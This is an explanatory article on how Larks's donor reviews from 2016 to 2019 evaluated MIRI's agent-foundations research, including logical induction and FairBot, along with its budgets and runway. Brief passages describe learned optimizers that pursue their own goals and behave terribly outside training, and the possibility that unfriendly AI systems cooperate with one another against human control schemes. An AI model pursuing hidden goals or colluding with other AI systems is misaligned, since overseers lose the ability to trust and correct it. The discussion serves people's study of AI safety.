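# How annual donor reviews of AI safety organizations judged MIRI, 2016–2019

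## MIRI, its donors and the need for a comparison

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In the 2010s it was funded by donations and grants and did mainly mathematical research on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Every December from 2016, an investor using the pseudonym Larks published a review of the year's AI safety research for donors deciding where to give. Larks compared what each organization had produced with what it had spent, and recommended MIRI in 2016 and 2017 but declined to in 2018 and 2019, after MIRI had stopped publishing most of its results. The four reviews raise the question of how an outsider can judge abstract research, and what they can still judge when the researchers don't publish it.

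### MIRI in 2016

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For several years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. It took its present name in 2013 and turned to technical research, according to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that examined MIRI closely in 2016. MIRI was a small organization outside academia. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, expected to spend up to $2 million in 2016, and had seven researchers in early 2017.

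MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) records income of $2,285,200, 44 percent more than the year before, from 571 funders. Two gifts, $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and $300,000 from an individual donor, Blake Borgeson, made up about a third of that income. MIRI retained 89 percent of the dollars given by its 2015 funders, compared with an average of 46 percent for American charities.

### An agent that meets its own copy

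Most of the research fell under an agenda that MIRI published in December 2014. MIRI named it "agent foundations" in a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), to distinguish it from a second agenda closer to present-day machine learning. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and MIRI aimed to describe correct reasoning and decision-making for an idealized agent.

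*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) used chess as an analogy for this. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that lays out the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the end positions. Nobody can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands the idea knows what a practical chess program should approximate. MIRI wanted an equivalent description for intelligence in general.

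One of the agenda's problems shows what was missing. Two computer programs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each loses 1 point; if both defect, each loses 2; if only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. The usual argument for defecting holds the opponent's choice fixed. Against a cooperator, a program that defects loses 0 points instead of 1, and against a defector it loses 2 instead of 3, so defecting is better either way.

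Now suppose that the two programs are exact copies and that each has this information. Neither can affect the other physically, but they will make the same choice, so the cases in which they differ cannot occur. That leaves a loss of 1 each or a loss of 2 each, and cooperation comes out ahead. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that the usual argument picks the wrong action because it ignores a logical connection between the players. (Some philosophers accept the arithmetic and still hold that defecting is rational, since one player's choice does not cause the other's.)

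Choosing is easier against an exact copy than against an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98 percent of the time. To choose well, the agent has to work out what else would be different if its own program gave a different answer. But a deterministic program gives only one answer, so the agent has to reason about something that logically cannot happen, and there was no accepted theory of how to do this.

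A related problem arises when an agent designs a successor more intelligent than itself. It cannot check in advance everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It could instead try to argue that the successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. By Löb's theorem, however, a formal system that proves "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" can already prove the statement. A system that proved this for every statement would therefore also prove false ones, such as 0 = 1. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle. By 2014 MIRI's researchers had partial solutions to it in simplified models.

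### Why few people could judge the work

All this was far from any machine that existed. Soares and Fallenstein distinguished knowing precisely what problem an intelligent system has to solve from knowing why a particular system will solve it. They wrote that work on the second had to wait until someone developed practical systems smarter than people. A donor in 2016 therefore could not ask for a demonstration. A theorem about self-trust might be correct but useless, and no experiment available at the time would have shown that it was useless.

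There were also few specialists to consult or to referee MIRI's research, because its agenda deliberately favoured "uncrowded" problems, which ordinary AI research might never solve. Soares and Fallenstein thought program verification, the mathematical checking of software, was crucial, but they left it out because a lively community already worked on it. This focus on uncrowded problems was a point in MIRI's favour, since hardly anyone else would have done the same research.

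Robert Wiblin (2016), in *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation*, wrote that giving to MIRI without technical expertise was "partly an act of faith". He felt able to assess whether AI risk was an important cause and whether MIRI's staff were competent and trustworthy, and he was satisfied on both counts. But he could not evaluate the quality of MIRI's past research or whether its priorities made sense compared with the alternatives.

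Expertise and money were only a limited help in evaluating MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisors to review five MIRI results and commissioned reviews from eight academics. For one paper, it struggled to find even one outside reviewer with the right background. Daniel Dewey, a program officer there, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. At the end, Open Philanthropy's staff were still not confident that they fully understood the research.

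MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions than they had time for. If that was right, an unfavourable review was weak evidence against the research. But this defence is uncomfortable because it leaves a donor with no obvious test that MIRI could have failed.

### What GiveWell's donors were used to

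Many people considering a gift to MIRI belonged to the effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours' *The effective altruism guide to donating this giving season* describes the movement's members as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how best to promote the wellbeing of all. Their model for choosing a charity was GiveWell, a nonprofit that investigates charities and publishes its reasoning. GiveWell's *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2021) lists four criteria: evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, transparency and room for more funding.

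GiveWell (2021) illustrates the standard with an example from Guinea, where $4,500 buys and delivers about 1,001 mosquito nets. About 795 of them are used, protecting 1,431 people, of whom about 12 would ordinarily die in a year from any cause. Studies suggest that nets reduce this number to about 11.4. Over the 2.1 years that the nets last, they avert 1.3 deaths, which GiveWell reduces to 1.0 because the donation leads other funders to move some of their money elsewhere. Every step could be wrong, and GiveWell (2026) still calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough", but each step is a factual claim that someone can check.

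Four ideas from this kind of analysis recur in the argument over MIRI.

*Average cost-effectiveness* is the total result divided by the total cost. A charity that saves 200 lives with $1 million spends an average of $5,000 per life saved.

*Marginal cost-effectiveness* is how much good the next dollar does. If another $1 million would save 100 lives, the marginal cost of saving a life is $10,000. A donor needs the marginal figure but usually has only the average one, which overstates the effect of new money when returns are diminishing, as EA Forum's *Room for more funding* points out. Shortly before Larks's first review, GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016) ranked funding gaps instead of whole organizations, because a charity's first million dollars can do something very different from its twentieth.

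A charity has *room for more funding* if it can use extra money to do more of its good work. GiveWell argued that Smile Train, which pays for surgery, lacked such room because it was short of surgeons rather than money.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway. According to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, a 2026 grant will pay for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which 46 million would not otherwise reach anyone. Only those 46 million count towards the grant's impact. The equivalent for research is replaceability, or how likely it is that someone else would have done the same work.

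These ideas also apply to a research institute, though less neatly. To judge what additional money would do, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for papers by its newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them and not for the founders' past achievements. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would spend no additional time on fundraising, and that MIRI would put any money beyond that into prizes for open questions in AI safety. MIRI's plans therefore left room for more funding, but hiring was less certain, which was Smile Train's problem on a smaller scale. MIRI reported that its research team had grown somewhat more slowly than expected in 2016, and that one project with a $75,000 grant had collapsed because MIRI could not fill the post in time.

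### No count of lives saved

GiveWell's unit of comparison does not carry over to AI safety. GiveWell can compare a bed net with a deworming pill because it can measure both by their effects on people, such as deaths averted, years of life gained or higher income later on. An AI safety paper does good, if it does any, by lowering the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. Nobody can observe that probability before or after the paper, and a controlled trial is impossible because there is no population of worlds to divide into treatment and control groups.

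The steps are also much harder to follow than those in Guinea. A donation pays a researcher, the researcher proves a theorem, other researchers build on it, the designers of some future system use their work, and the system is safer. An outsider can check the first two steps and, after some years, perhaps the third. If one donor guesses that a paper cuts the risk of catastrophe by one part in a million and another guesses one part in a billion, their estimates of its value differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither has data that would persuade the other. Without such data, Larks read the papers, judged their contribution and compared them with budgets.

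### The choice in front of a small donor

A few years earlier, when Open Philanthropy first surveyed the field, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each ran on about $1 million a year, and only a couple of newer organizations worked on the same issues. By the end of 2016, donors had several plausible recipients, including three that Larks would repeatedly compare with MIRI.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on technical AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety and broad questions about humanity's long-term future. It reported that it had grown by a third in 2016. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a new academic group at the University of California, Berkeley, with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Seth Baum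 and Tony Barrett ran on a far smaller budget, studied AI alongside other threats to civilization.

Small donors could also see what a much larger one, Open Philanthropy, had done. In 2016 it recommended $500,000 for MIRI, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. But Open Philanthropy stated "strong reservations" about the research and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year. In 2017 it followed with $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of one MIRI result. The balance of its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical.

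Someone with $1,000 to give could not use these sums to decide where to give it. Open Philanthropy had based the first grant partly on things other than recent research, including MIRI's early role in publicizing the problem and the time its staff had spent on the review. It had also chosen the amount to signal its attitude, and thought a case could be made for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It had not compared MIRI with other organizations, so readers of its long and frank assessment learned a good deal about MIRI's strengths and weaknesses, but not whether the next $1,000 would do more there or at FHI.

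## How Larks turned a year of papers into a donation decision

Larks set out to compare AI safety organizations with one another, which Open Philanthropy had not done. In December 2016 he knew of evaluations of single organizations but had seen nobody compare them. His background was in institutional investment, and he likened his role to GiveWell's and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies' results and advises investors on what to buy.

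Larks had no standard unit for results, so he relied on judgement throughout. He gathered about a year's worth of papers, summarized and judged those he had time to read, and asked whether anyone else would have produced them. He divided the credit for joint papers among the authors' institutions and compared each organization's research with its budget. He then considered each organization's reserves and need for more money before deciding where to give.

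### Reading a year of papers

Because Larks published his reviews in December, he could not cover the whole calendar year. He included papers from the previous December instead, so a paper that FHI researchers released in December 2015 counted towards 2016.

Larks told a reader in 2018 that he had no great system for keeping up with the literature. He looked at organizations' websites (many of them out of date) and researchers' own pages, followed references backwards from recent papers, and searched for new work that cited influential older papers. He also asked the organizations what he had missed. Even so, after the 2018 review the director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge group that studies several threats to civilization, posted a list of 14 more publications by its researchers, though many of the publications had little to do with AI.

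Larks usually gave a paper one paragraph of summary and comment. In 2019, for example, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested how well learning algorithms avoid catastrophes in environments not used in training. Larks objected that the hazard, lava, was the same in training and the test. He suspected that the algorithms did badly simply because the penalty for touching it in training was only −1. If so, the experiment revealed little about how an AI system would handle unfamiliar dangers.

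Larks gave papers different weights, crediting a new result more than a clearer explanation of an old one. He gave the most credit to mathematics, which he considered a credible sign of quality to both donors and mainstream AI researchers. Theorems also accumulate, whereas a new introductory survey often replaces the previous one. He came to value papers on strategy, such as how governments or laboratories should behave, less over time, and by 2018 few of them still changed his views. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a response to a later review, contains a similar complaint that most strategy write-ups teach the reader little, though the subject is important and useful work on it is extremely hard.

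Larks acknowledged in 2019 that his preference for mathematics led him to give most weight to the papers he was least able to judge, because as a non-expert he found "wordy" papers much easier to evaluate than technical ones. That year he called a CHAI paper on learning people's biases excellent, although he did not really understand why its agent had learned as well as it did. He also disclosed in 2018 and 2019 that he had not generally checked the proofs and trusted researchers to have reported their simulations honestly.

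Larks thought that the growing field produced a lot of poor work, including many papers whose whole message was to let machine learning work out ethics, and that peer review did little to stop it. He mostly followed the academic custom of ignoring such papers, though he doubted it was wise. People he respected sometimes took seriously work he found pointless, and he had learned only by chance that others thought badly of work he admired. Donors therefore could not tell from a paper's absence whether Larks thought it was bad or had not read it.

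### Replaceability and shared credit

Some safety problems will appear early and in a mild form in products such as self-driving cars. Companies have their own reasons to solve these, so a donor who funds the research may only be paying for work that would have been done anyway. Companies don't have the same incentive to work on problems that arise only with machines more intelligent than people. Larks therefore gave extra credit for work that nobody else was likely to do, and MIRI's abstract mathematics did very well on this criterion.

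But researchers may also leave a problem alone because they think it is pointless. Replaceability affects how much of a paper's value a donor can claim, but a useless theorem has no value to claim, even if nobody else would have proved it. Larks wrote in 2019 that research on present-day systems gets faster feedback but is easier to replace, while reasoning directly about superintelligence takes "much more faith in theoretical arguments". In 2018 he had said that he did not know how to value one against the other.

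Larks also marked down work that was likely to make AI more powerful as well as safer. In 2017 he gave little credit to papers that improved the safety of existing systems without addressing the larger problems, because he thought they probably brought unsafe human-level AI closer.

Most of the papers had several authors, often at different institutions. In 2016 Larks gave most of the credit to the first author's institution, because in most academic fields the first author does most of the work (economists, who list names alphabetically, are an exception). When an author belonged to both a university and an organization working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, he credited the organization. He counted Stuart Armstrong, who had ties to both FHI and MIRI, under FHI. In the later reviews he placed each paper under the organization that led it and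 listed the other contributors separately.

Larks raised an objection to his own rules. They gave an organization less credit for papers with outside co-authors, but if those co-authors spread interest in safety, the organization should perhaps get more credit for attracting them. He made some allowance for this, calling such collaborations "incredibly valuable" when Armstrong wrote a paper with a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

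### Organizations rather than researchers

Larks preferred to judge organizations, partly because this helped to keep them accountable, although a donor who admires a particular result could pay its main author directly. He also argued that focusing on individuals still left the question of which organization to fund. That choice makes little difference if only the researchers' skill matters and the same people will get hired somewhere, but if organizations differ in whom they hire, the donor has to judge the organizations.

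This argument is weaker when researchers change organizations. Jessica Taylor, whose work Larks admired, left MIRI in 2017, but the papers she wrote there remained part of its record. A donor who relies on last year's papers may be rewarding an institute for the work of someone who has left. In 2018 Larks announced that he would also start giving money to individual researchers who had already done useful work, with no application process.

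### Papers rather than outreach

Larks concentrated on papers partly because he could assess them. Interest in AI safety grew quickly in these years, but he could not tell whose talks, books or conferences deserved the credit. He also had a simple model of how the field would succeed: researchers identify interesting problems, which draws in new people, and then solve some of them, which brings prestige and draws in more. If that is right, good technical papers also serve as outreach.

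He was much more doubtful about politics. He argued that governments consult experts to settle technical questions, so useful regulation will not come before leading AI researchers agree that it is needed. A campaign for regulation could make concern about AI safety look like ignorant opposition to genetically modified food and turn those researchers against it. He concluded that policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good. Seth Baum of GCRI, which did policy work of its own, replied in 2019 that much policy, such as coordinating developers or harmonizing standards, does not restrict AI.

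Outreach may matter a great deal and still be hard to measure, even if Larks was right about regulation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded to do outreach, persuaded many leading AI researchers to sign an open letter, which a White House report on AI later mentioned. Larks thought the institute had plausibly helped make AI safety respectable, but he could not say how much. He gave no verdict on the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which trains people in reasoning and had helped MIRI find staff, because he did not know how to evaluate it and preferred to say nothing rather than evaluate it badly.

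The same rule counted against blog posts and workshops, though less as time went on. In 2016 Larks left blog posts out of his review, explaining that it was hard enough to understand the papers. By 2018 he was reviewing several series of posts alongside the papers. He remained wary of workshops, since a good one should lead to papers he could judge. But some workshops exist to find new researchers, and their success can't be judged from papers. In 2019 he wrote that the recruitment workshops MIRI ran with CFAR seemed very valuable, though he noted that he had no first-hand experience of them. A reader then asked why CFAR had no entry of its own.

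### Track records and new organizations

A review of past output favours organizations that have had time to produce some. Larks accepted this bias. He argued that people who know a new group well should fund its first years, and that the group can turn to a larger number of less expert donors once it has a record that strangers can check. A start-up similarly raises money from early investors before it sells shares to the public.

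CHAI opened in August 2016 with more than $5 million, and Larks decided to wait. He reasoned that if CHAI could not produce much research with that sum, a little more was unlikely to help. He allowed for one exception, which was that a small donation might give a group the minimum it needed to hire a critical mass of talented people. In 2017 CHAI was not looking for money. Larks first reviewed it in detail in 2018, was impressed, and donated.

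Waiting for results before donating is harder on a group without wealthy early backers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's director, argued in 2016 that GCRI was badly placed to win large grants and so had never had the chance to show what it could do. He thought this was a reason to fund it, because donors would learn from the result. Larks gave to GCRI, but he justified the gifts by what it had already produced with very little money.

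A year is also a short time to judge research by. In 2016 Larks criticized CSER for having published nothing on its website over several years. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied a year later that CSER's first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015, and that until then he had been the only employee, working part-time on grant applications and planning. By the 2016 review CSER had been doing research for about a year, and papers in a new field often take longer than that to write and get through peer review. Larks had said he hoped output did not vary too much from year to year, and in 2018 he accepted that timing might explain CSER's slow start.

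### Setting research against budgets

Research per dollar is easiest to compare when two organizations do similar work. In 2018 Larks compared GCRI with CSER, since both studied several kinds of catastrophe and mainly wrote about strategy. He was not sure that GCRI had produced less in total than CSER. CSER's budget was about $1 million a year, while GCRI spent about $140,000, so GCRI clearly gave donors more research for their money.

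Most of the comparisons were harder. In 2016 MIRI spent about $1.75 million and GCRI about $170,000, so on average cost-effectiveness MIRI was the better choice only if its research was worth more than ten times as much as GCRI's. Judging that meant deciding, for example, how many papers on strategy a theorem about self-trust was worth. Larks never put a number on such a ratio, so readers could see what he thought of each paper but not how he weighed one kind of research against another.

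Larks started from these averages and then considered why an additional dollar might achieve more or less. He suspected that several effective altruist organizations had produced less per dollar as they grew. He thought that very small groups lose advantages when they expand, such as easy coordination and founders who will work for almost nothing, and that larger groups have already lost them. He therefore preferred to fund either very small or fairly large groups, unless a small one needed the money to survive.

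Larks thought that Open Philanthropy's focus on papers by MIRI's newer staff was plausibly a mistake. Investors worry about companies that "buy growth" to conceal trouble in their main business, and a research group might do the same. Suppose a group's founders produce 10 units of good research a year. They hire two people who produce 4 units between them, then relax and produce only 7 themselves. Someone who read only the newcomers' papers would see a gain of 4 units, but the total has risen only from 10 to 11. This is a good reason to look at the whole organization as well as its recruits. But it doesn't make the average a reliable guide, because in this example the old average would have predicted a gain much larger than 1.

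### How long the money would last

In the later reviews Larks also estimated each organization's runway, the time it could operate on the money it had or had been promised. He treated this as a rough measure of urgency. In 2019 he divided cash and pledged funding by the budget planned for 2020:

| Organization | Cash and pledges ($ million) | 2020 budget ($ million) | Runway (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
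| MIRI | 9.35 | 6.80 | 1.4 |
| CHAI | 4.65 | 2.15 | 2.2 |
| GCRI | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.2 |

The calculation assumes that no new donations arrive and that spending goes to plan. Larks called it "very naïve". MIRI and CHAI gave him more elaborate calculations in 2018, but he wanted one he could apply to everybody.

His 2018 formula was slightly different because it subtracted committed annual funding from the coming year's budget before dividing. A charity might have $3 million in reserves, a $2 million budget, and a supporter who has promised $500,000 every year. Under the 2018 formula, it would draw only $1.5 million a year from its reserves, so they would last two years, compared with a year and a half under the 2019 formula. The 2018 formula describes such a charity better, but it can count a grant twice if the reserves already include the promised money.

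Larks did not want charities to hold too much in reserve, because the money could be spent on research, there or elsewhere, and because a charity with large reserves has less need to convince donors that its work is valuable. In 2018 he thought a year's runway was plenty. A reader pointed out that a charity with one annual fundraising drive would then come close to bankruptcy every year, whereas 18 months would leave it half a year to recover from a bad drive. Larks replied that a charity with a year's money at the start of December could raise nothing and still survive until the following December. But he conceded that this amounted to waiting for other December donors to step in first, and in 2019 he raised his limit to about 18 months.

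Others thought even this was too strict. Baum warned that short runways might put off senior researchers with families and mortgages. Another reader suggested that organizations short of money are more likely to chase quick, impressive-looking results, which would be a particular danger for abstract research.

Runway never decided where Larks donated. In 2019 he planned to donate to GCRI, which had a shorter runway than MIRI, and to CHAI, which had a longer one, but not to MIRI, because it disclosed so little. He gave more weight to need when an organization seemed to have little use for extra money. He rated FHI's research very highly in 2018 and 2019 but doubted that it needed more funding, because it seemed shorter of talent than of money. He also praised DeepMind and OpenAI but saw no practical way for small donors to support their work.

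### Verdicts in cipher

Larks combined all this without a formula. In 2017 and 2018 he wrote that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had weighed productivity against resources subjectively. He usually divided his own donation among several organizations. In 2016 a reader asked why, since a small donor who knows where money does the most good has little reason to give elsewhere. Splitting makes more sense if many readers will probably copy the choice.

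Larks wanted readers to reach their own conclusions first, so he printed his decisions in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. "MIRI" becomes "ZVEV", and applying the cipher again restores the original because the alphabet has 26 letters. Anyone could decode the decisions in seconds, so the cipher only kept readers from seeing them by accident. By the time readers reached them, they had already read his opinions of the papers.

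### Larks as an outsider with friends inside

Larks worked mainly from public information, and in 2019 he told readers that he was not the person to ask for "the inside scoop". He thought that many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area looked above all for brilliant individuals who "get it", and he feared that they overfunded good talkers and their own acquaintances. In 2016 he had complained about Open Philanthropy's personal ties to MIRI, saying that one would normally hope analysts did not share a house with the people they assessed. Judging published research leaves less room for such favouritism, and readers can check the research themselves. But much of the field's discussion took place in private documents, and Larks admitted that he was probably missing relevant facts.

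Larks had personal ties to some of the organizations he reviewed. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still called the Singularity Institute, had donated to it for many years, and had once applied for a job at FHI. In 2018 he listed friends at ten organizations, including MIRI, FHI, CSER and CHAI. He had essentially none at GCRI, and suggested that readers who worried about bias should give GCRI more weight. He reported no financial ties except as a donor. In 2019 he declined to evaluate the grantmaking of Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund because he had conflicts of interest with both.

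Before publication, Larks sent drafts to most of the organizations and asked a few independent readers to comment. The organizations could correct mistakes, but they also gained some influence over the reviews. He left FHI out of the 2017 comparison at its request, although he said it would otherwise have been a strong candidate. In 2018, GCRI told him things that he could not disclose and that may have affected his conclusion, so readers could not check part of his reasoning.

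### Rohin Shah's review by ideas

Rohin Shah, a researcher at CHAI, covered much of the same literature in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. He selected from about 500 articles, linked to more than 300, and grouped related ideas together. He tried to explain each view in a way its authors would accept, and put his own opinions in italics. He left author and organization names out of the text, and suggested that readers use this to judge the arguments without relying on trust in whoever made them.

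Larks and Shah both discussed *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. It describes how a training process that searches for a system that performs well may find one that pursues a goal of its own. The system is selected only if that goal produces good behaviour in training, but the same goal may lead to terrible behaviour in new circumstances. Shah used the idea to separate the problem of choosing a training goal that matches what people want from the problem of making sure that the trained system adopts it. He then followed the debate over whether "optimization" was the right concept for describing the danger. Larks listed and summarized the paper under MIRI, called it excellent and noted that researchers from FHI and OpenAI had helped to write it.

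A student of the field would learn more about the idea from Shah's summary, but not which organization had paid for it, what it had cost or whether more money would help. Shah was not trying to advise donors, and he could skip subjects he did not know well. He gave decision theory, which was central to MIRI's agenda, one sentence, in which he said he had not followed the work very much.

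## The 2016 review: MIRI comes first on the strength of a few papers

In his December 2016 review, Larks discussed ten pieces of writing under MIRI. Eight were papers he credited at least partly to MIRI, one was a paper that grew out of a MIRI-sponsored workshop, and one was a submission to the White House on AI safety. He put three of the papers on his list of the year's most valuable work, and because of these he ranked MIRI slightly ahead of FHI. Much of MIRI's work that year dealt with agents that have to reason about themselves. Larks warned that this work "requires a considerable belief in their long-term vision", because it rarely had any immediate use.

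### A market in mathematical claims

Larks called *Logical Induction* "a very impressive paper". It deals with uncertainty about things a reasoner could in principle work out. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi might sensibly give it a 10 percent chance of being a 7, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this. The theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as any claim that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory describes someone who has already drawn every possible conclusion, which no person or computer has done.

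*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a more limited reasoner whose beliefs are prices in a market. Every mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents means the reasoner gives the claim a 10 percent chance. Each day, a slow process proves some more theorems, and computer programs called traders buy and sell shares at that day's prices.

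In one of the paper's examples, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" for $3.60 and sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one of Goldbach's conjecture for a total of $1.13, so the trade costs $2.47. Because the market has mispriced simple arithmetic, the trader profits whether or not the conjecture is true. Its four shares are worth $4, so it gains $1.53 if the conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, it owes $1 on the share it sold and gains 53 cents.

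A good reasoner can make a few mistakes like this. The paper's criterion is that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can keep making money without limit while risking only a limited amount. ("Reasonably fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

The paper also gives a method for finding such prices. For any single trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The method combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and looks for such prices for the combined trader. This works only if traders adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Otherwise a claim such as "this claim's price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because everyone would buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or above, where it is false. With smooth orders, the price settles very close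 to 50 cents.

Many other properties follow from the criterion. If nobody has a fast way to predict distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, gives the example of a brilliant mathematician whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. The market comes to give new ones a high probability long before anyone can prove them. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of this kind, not all of which can hold together. Their method has the first 12, although they designed it to have only two, that a computer can run it and that traders cannot exploit it. The ten extra properties are good evidence that the criterion captures something general about reasoning, and Larks was struck by how many there were.

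Larks thought the paper was valuable for AI safety because it gave researchers a model of a reasoner that they could prove further results about before anyone could build one. MIRI suggested a more specific use in helping AI systems learn what people want. A system that sees someone make a losing move at chess should not conclude that they wanted to lose. It needs a model of a person who knows the rules but has not worked out all the consequences, and logical induction might provide one.

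That was still only a hope, as Garrabrant and colleagues called their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and does not choose which questions are worth thinking about. Most of its guarantees also apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the result, calls it a partial solution. The original paper attracted attention quickly. A week after MIRI's announcement, Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) introduced the subject on a mathematics blog. But a critic of MIRI remarked that autumn that the people blogging about the result were already close to MIRI or had worked there, so this early interest was weak evidence of outside approval.

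### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

Larks also praised a "cool and substantive result" about the prisoner's dilemma in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016). The paper considers a version in which each player is a program that can read the other's code. Earlier researchers had designed programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves, but a trivial change to one program's code, such as an added comment, makes both defect. Critch's program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

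Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough. This is surprising because each program's move seems to depend on the other's, so one would expect both searches to run out and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, the same result that makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a short enough proof, it is true, because finding such a proof makes FairBot cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the statement then has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

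The original theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch showed that the argument still works with a limit, as long as the limit is above some threshold. He then extended it from copies of one program to different programs with different limits, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. FairBot is also safe against cheats, because there is no valid proof that a program that is going to defect will cooperate.

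Larks thought this was a reasonable step towards understanding agents that must reason about more powerful ones, including improved versions of themselves. It does not solve that problem, because relying on another program's move in a game is much easier than trusting everything a successor might prove. Critch's theorem even extends the Löbian obstacle to reasoners with limited resources. Larks also saw the theorem as a warning to people who hoped to use game theory to get useful work out of unfriendly AI systems, because it suggested that such systems might cooperate with one another instead. He was not sure that MIRI would agree.

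### Players that can predict one another

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) is about players in a repeated game who try to learn each other's strategies. Each player lists the strategies an opponent might be using, gives each one a probability, and updates these probabilities as the game goes on. According to an older theorem, if every player gives the others' actual strategies some probability (a "grain of truth"), they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain much by changing strategy alone.

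But the opponents are choosing their strategies in the same way, so the list has to include a best response to any mixture of the strategies on it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the list might contain every strategy that cooperates until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these is also on the list, so the list is complete. If someone adds tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, the best response may no longer be on the list. Researchers had previously found complete lists only for small examples like this one.

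Leike and colleagues solved the general problem with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program could try to defeat the oracle by checking the prediction for its own output and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. With such an oracle, the researchers built a list that includes every strategy a computer could follow, together with the best responses to the list. A computer can approximate the oracle more and more closely but can't run it exactly.

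Larks found the mathematics impressive and thought the result useful because AI systems will eventually have to reason about other AI systems. Taylor and Fallenstein worked at MIRI, but he gave it only partial credit because Leike, the lead author, was at the Australian National University and later moved to DeepMind and FHI. Larks also credited some of the underlying ideas to Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI by the time of the review.

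Researchers were still developing the idea nine years later. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same approach to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own behaviour. One way a donor could judge the 2016 paper is by whether anyone built on it, and by that test it succeeded, though the later paper is also theoretical.

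### The papers that counted for little

Larks was much less enthusiastic about the other papers. *Inductive Coherence* was an earlier attempt at the problem that *Logical Induction* addressed, and he admitted he "didn't really follow the maths". He spent little time on another attempt, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, because MIRI had told him that *Logical Induction* largely superseded it.

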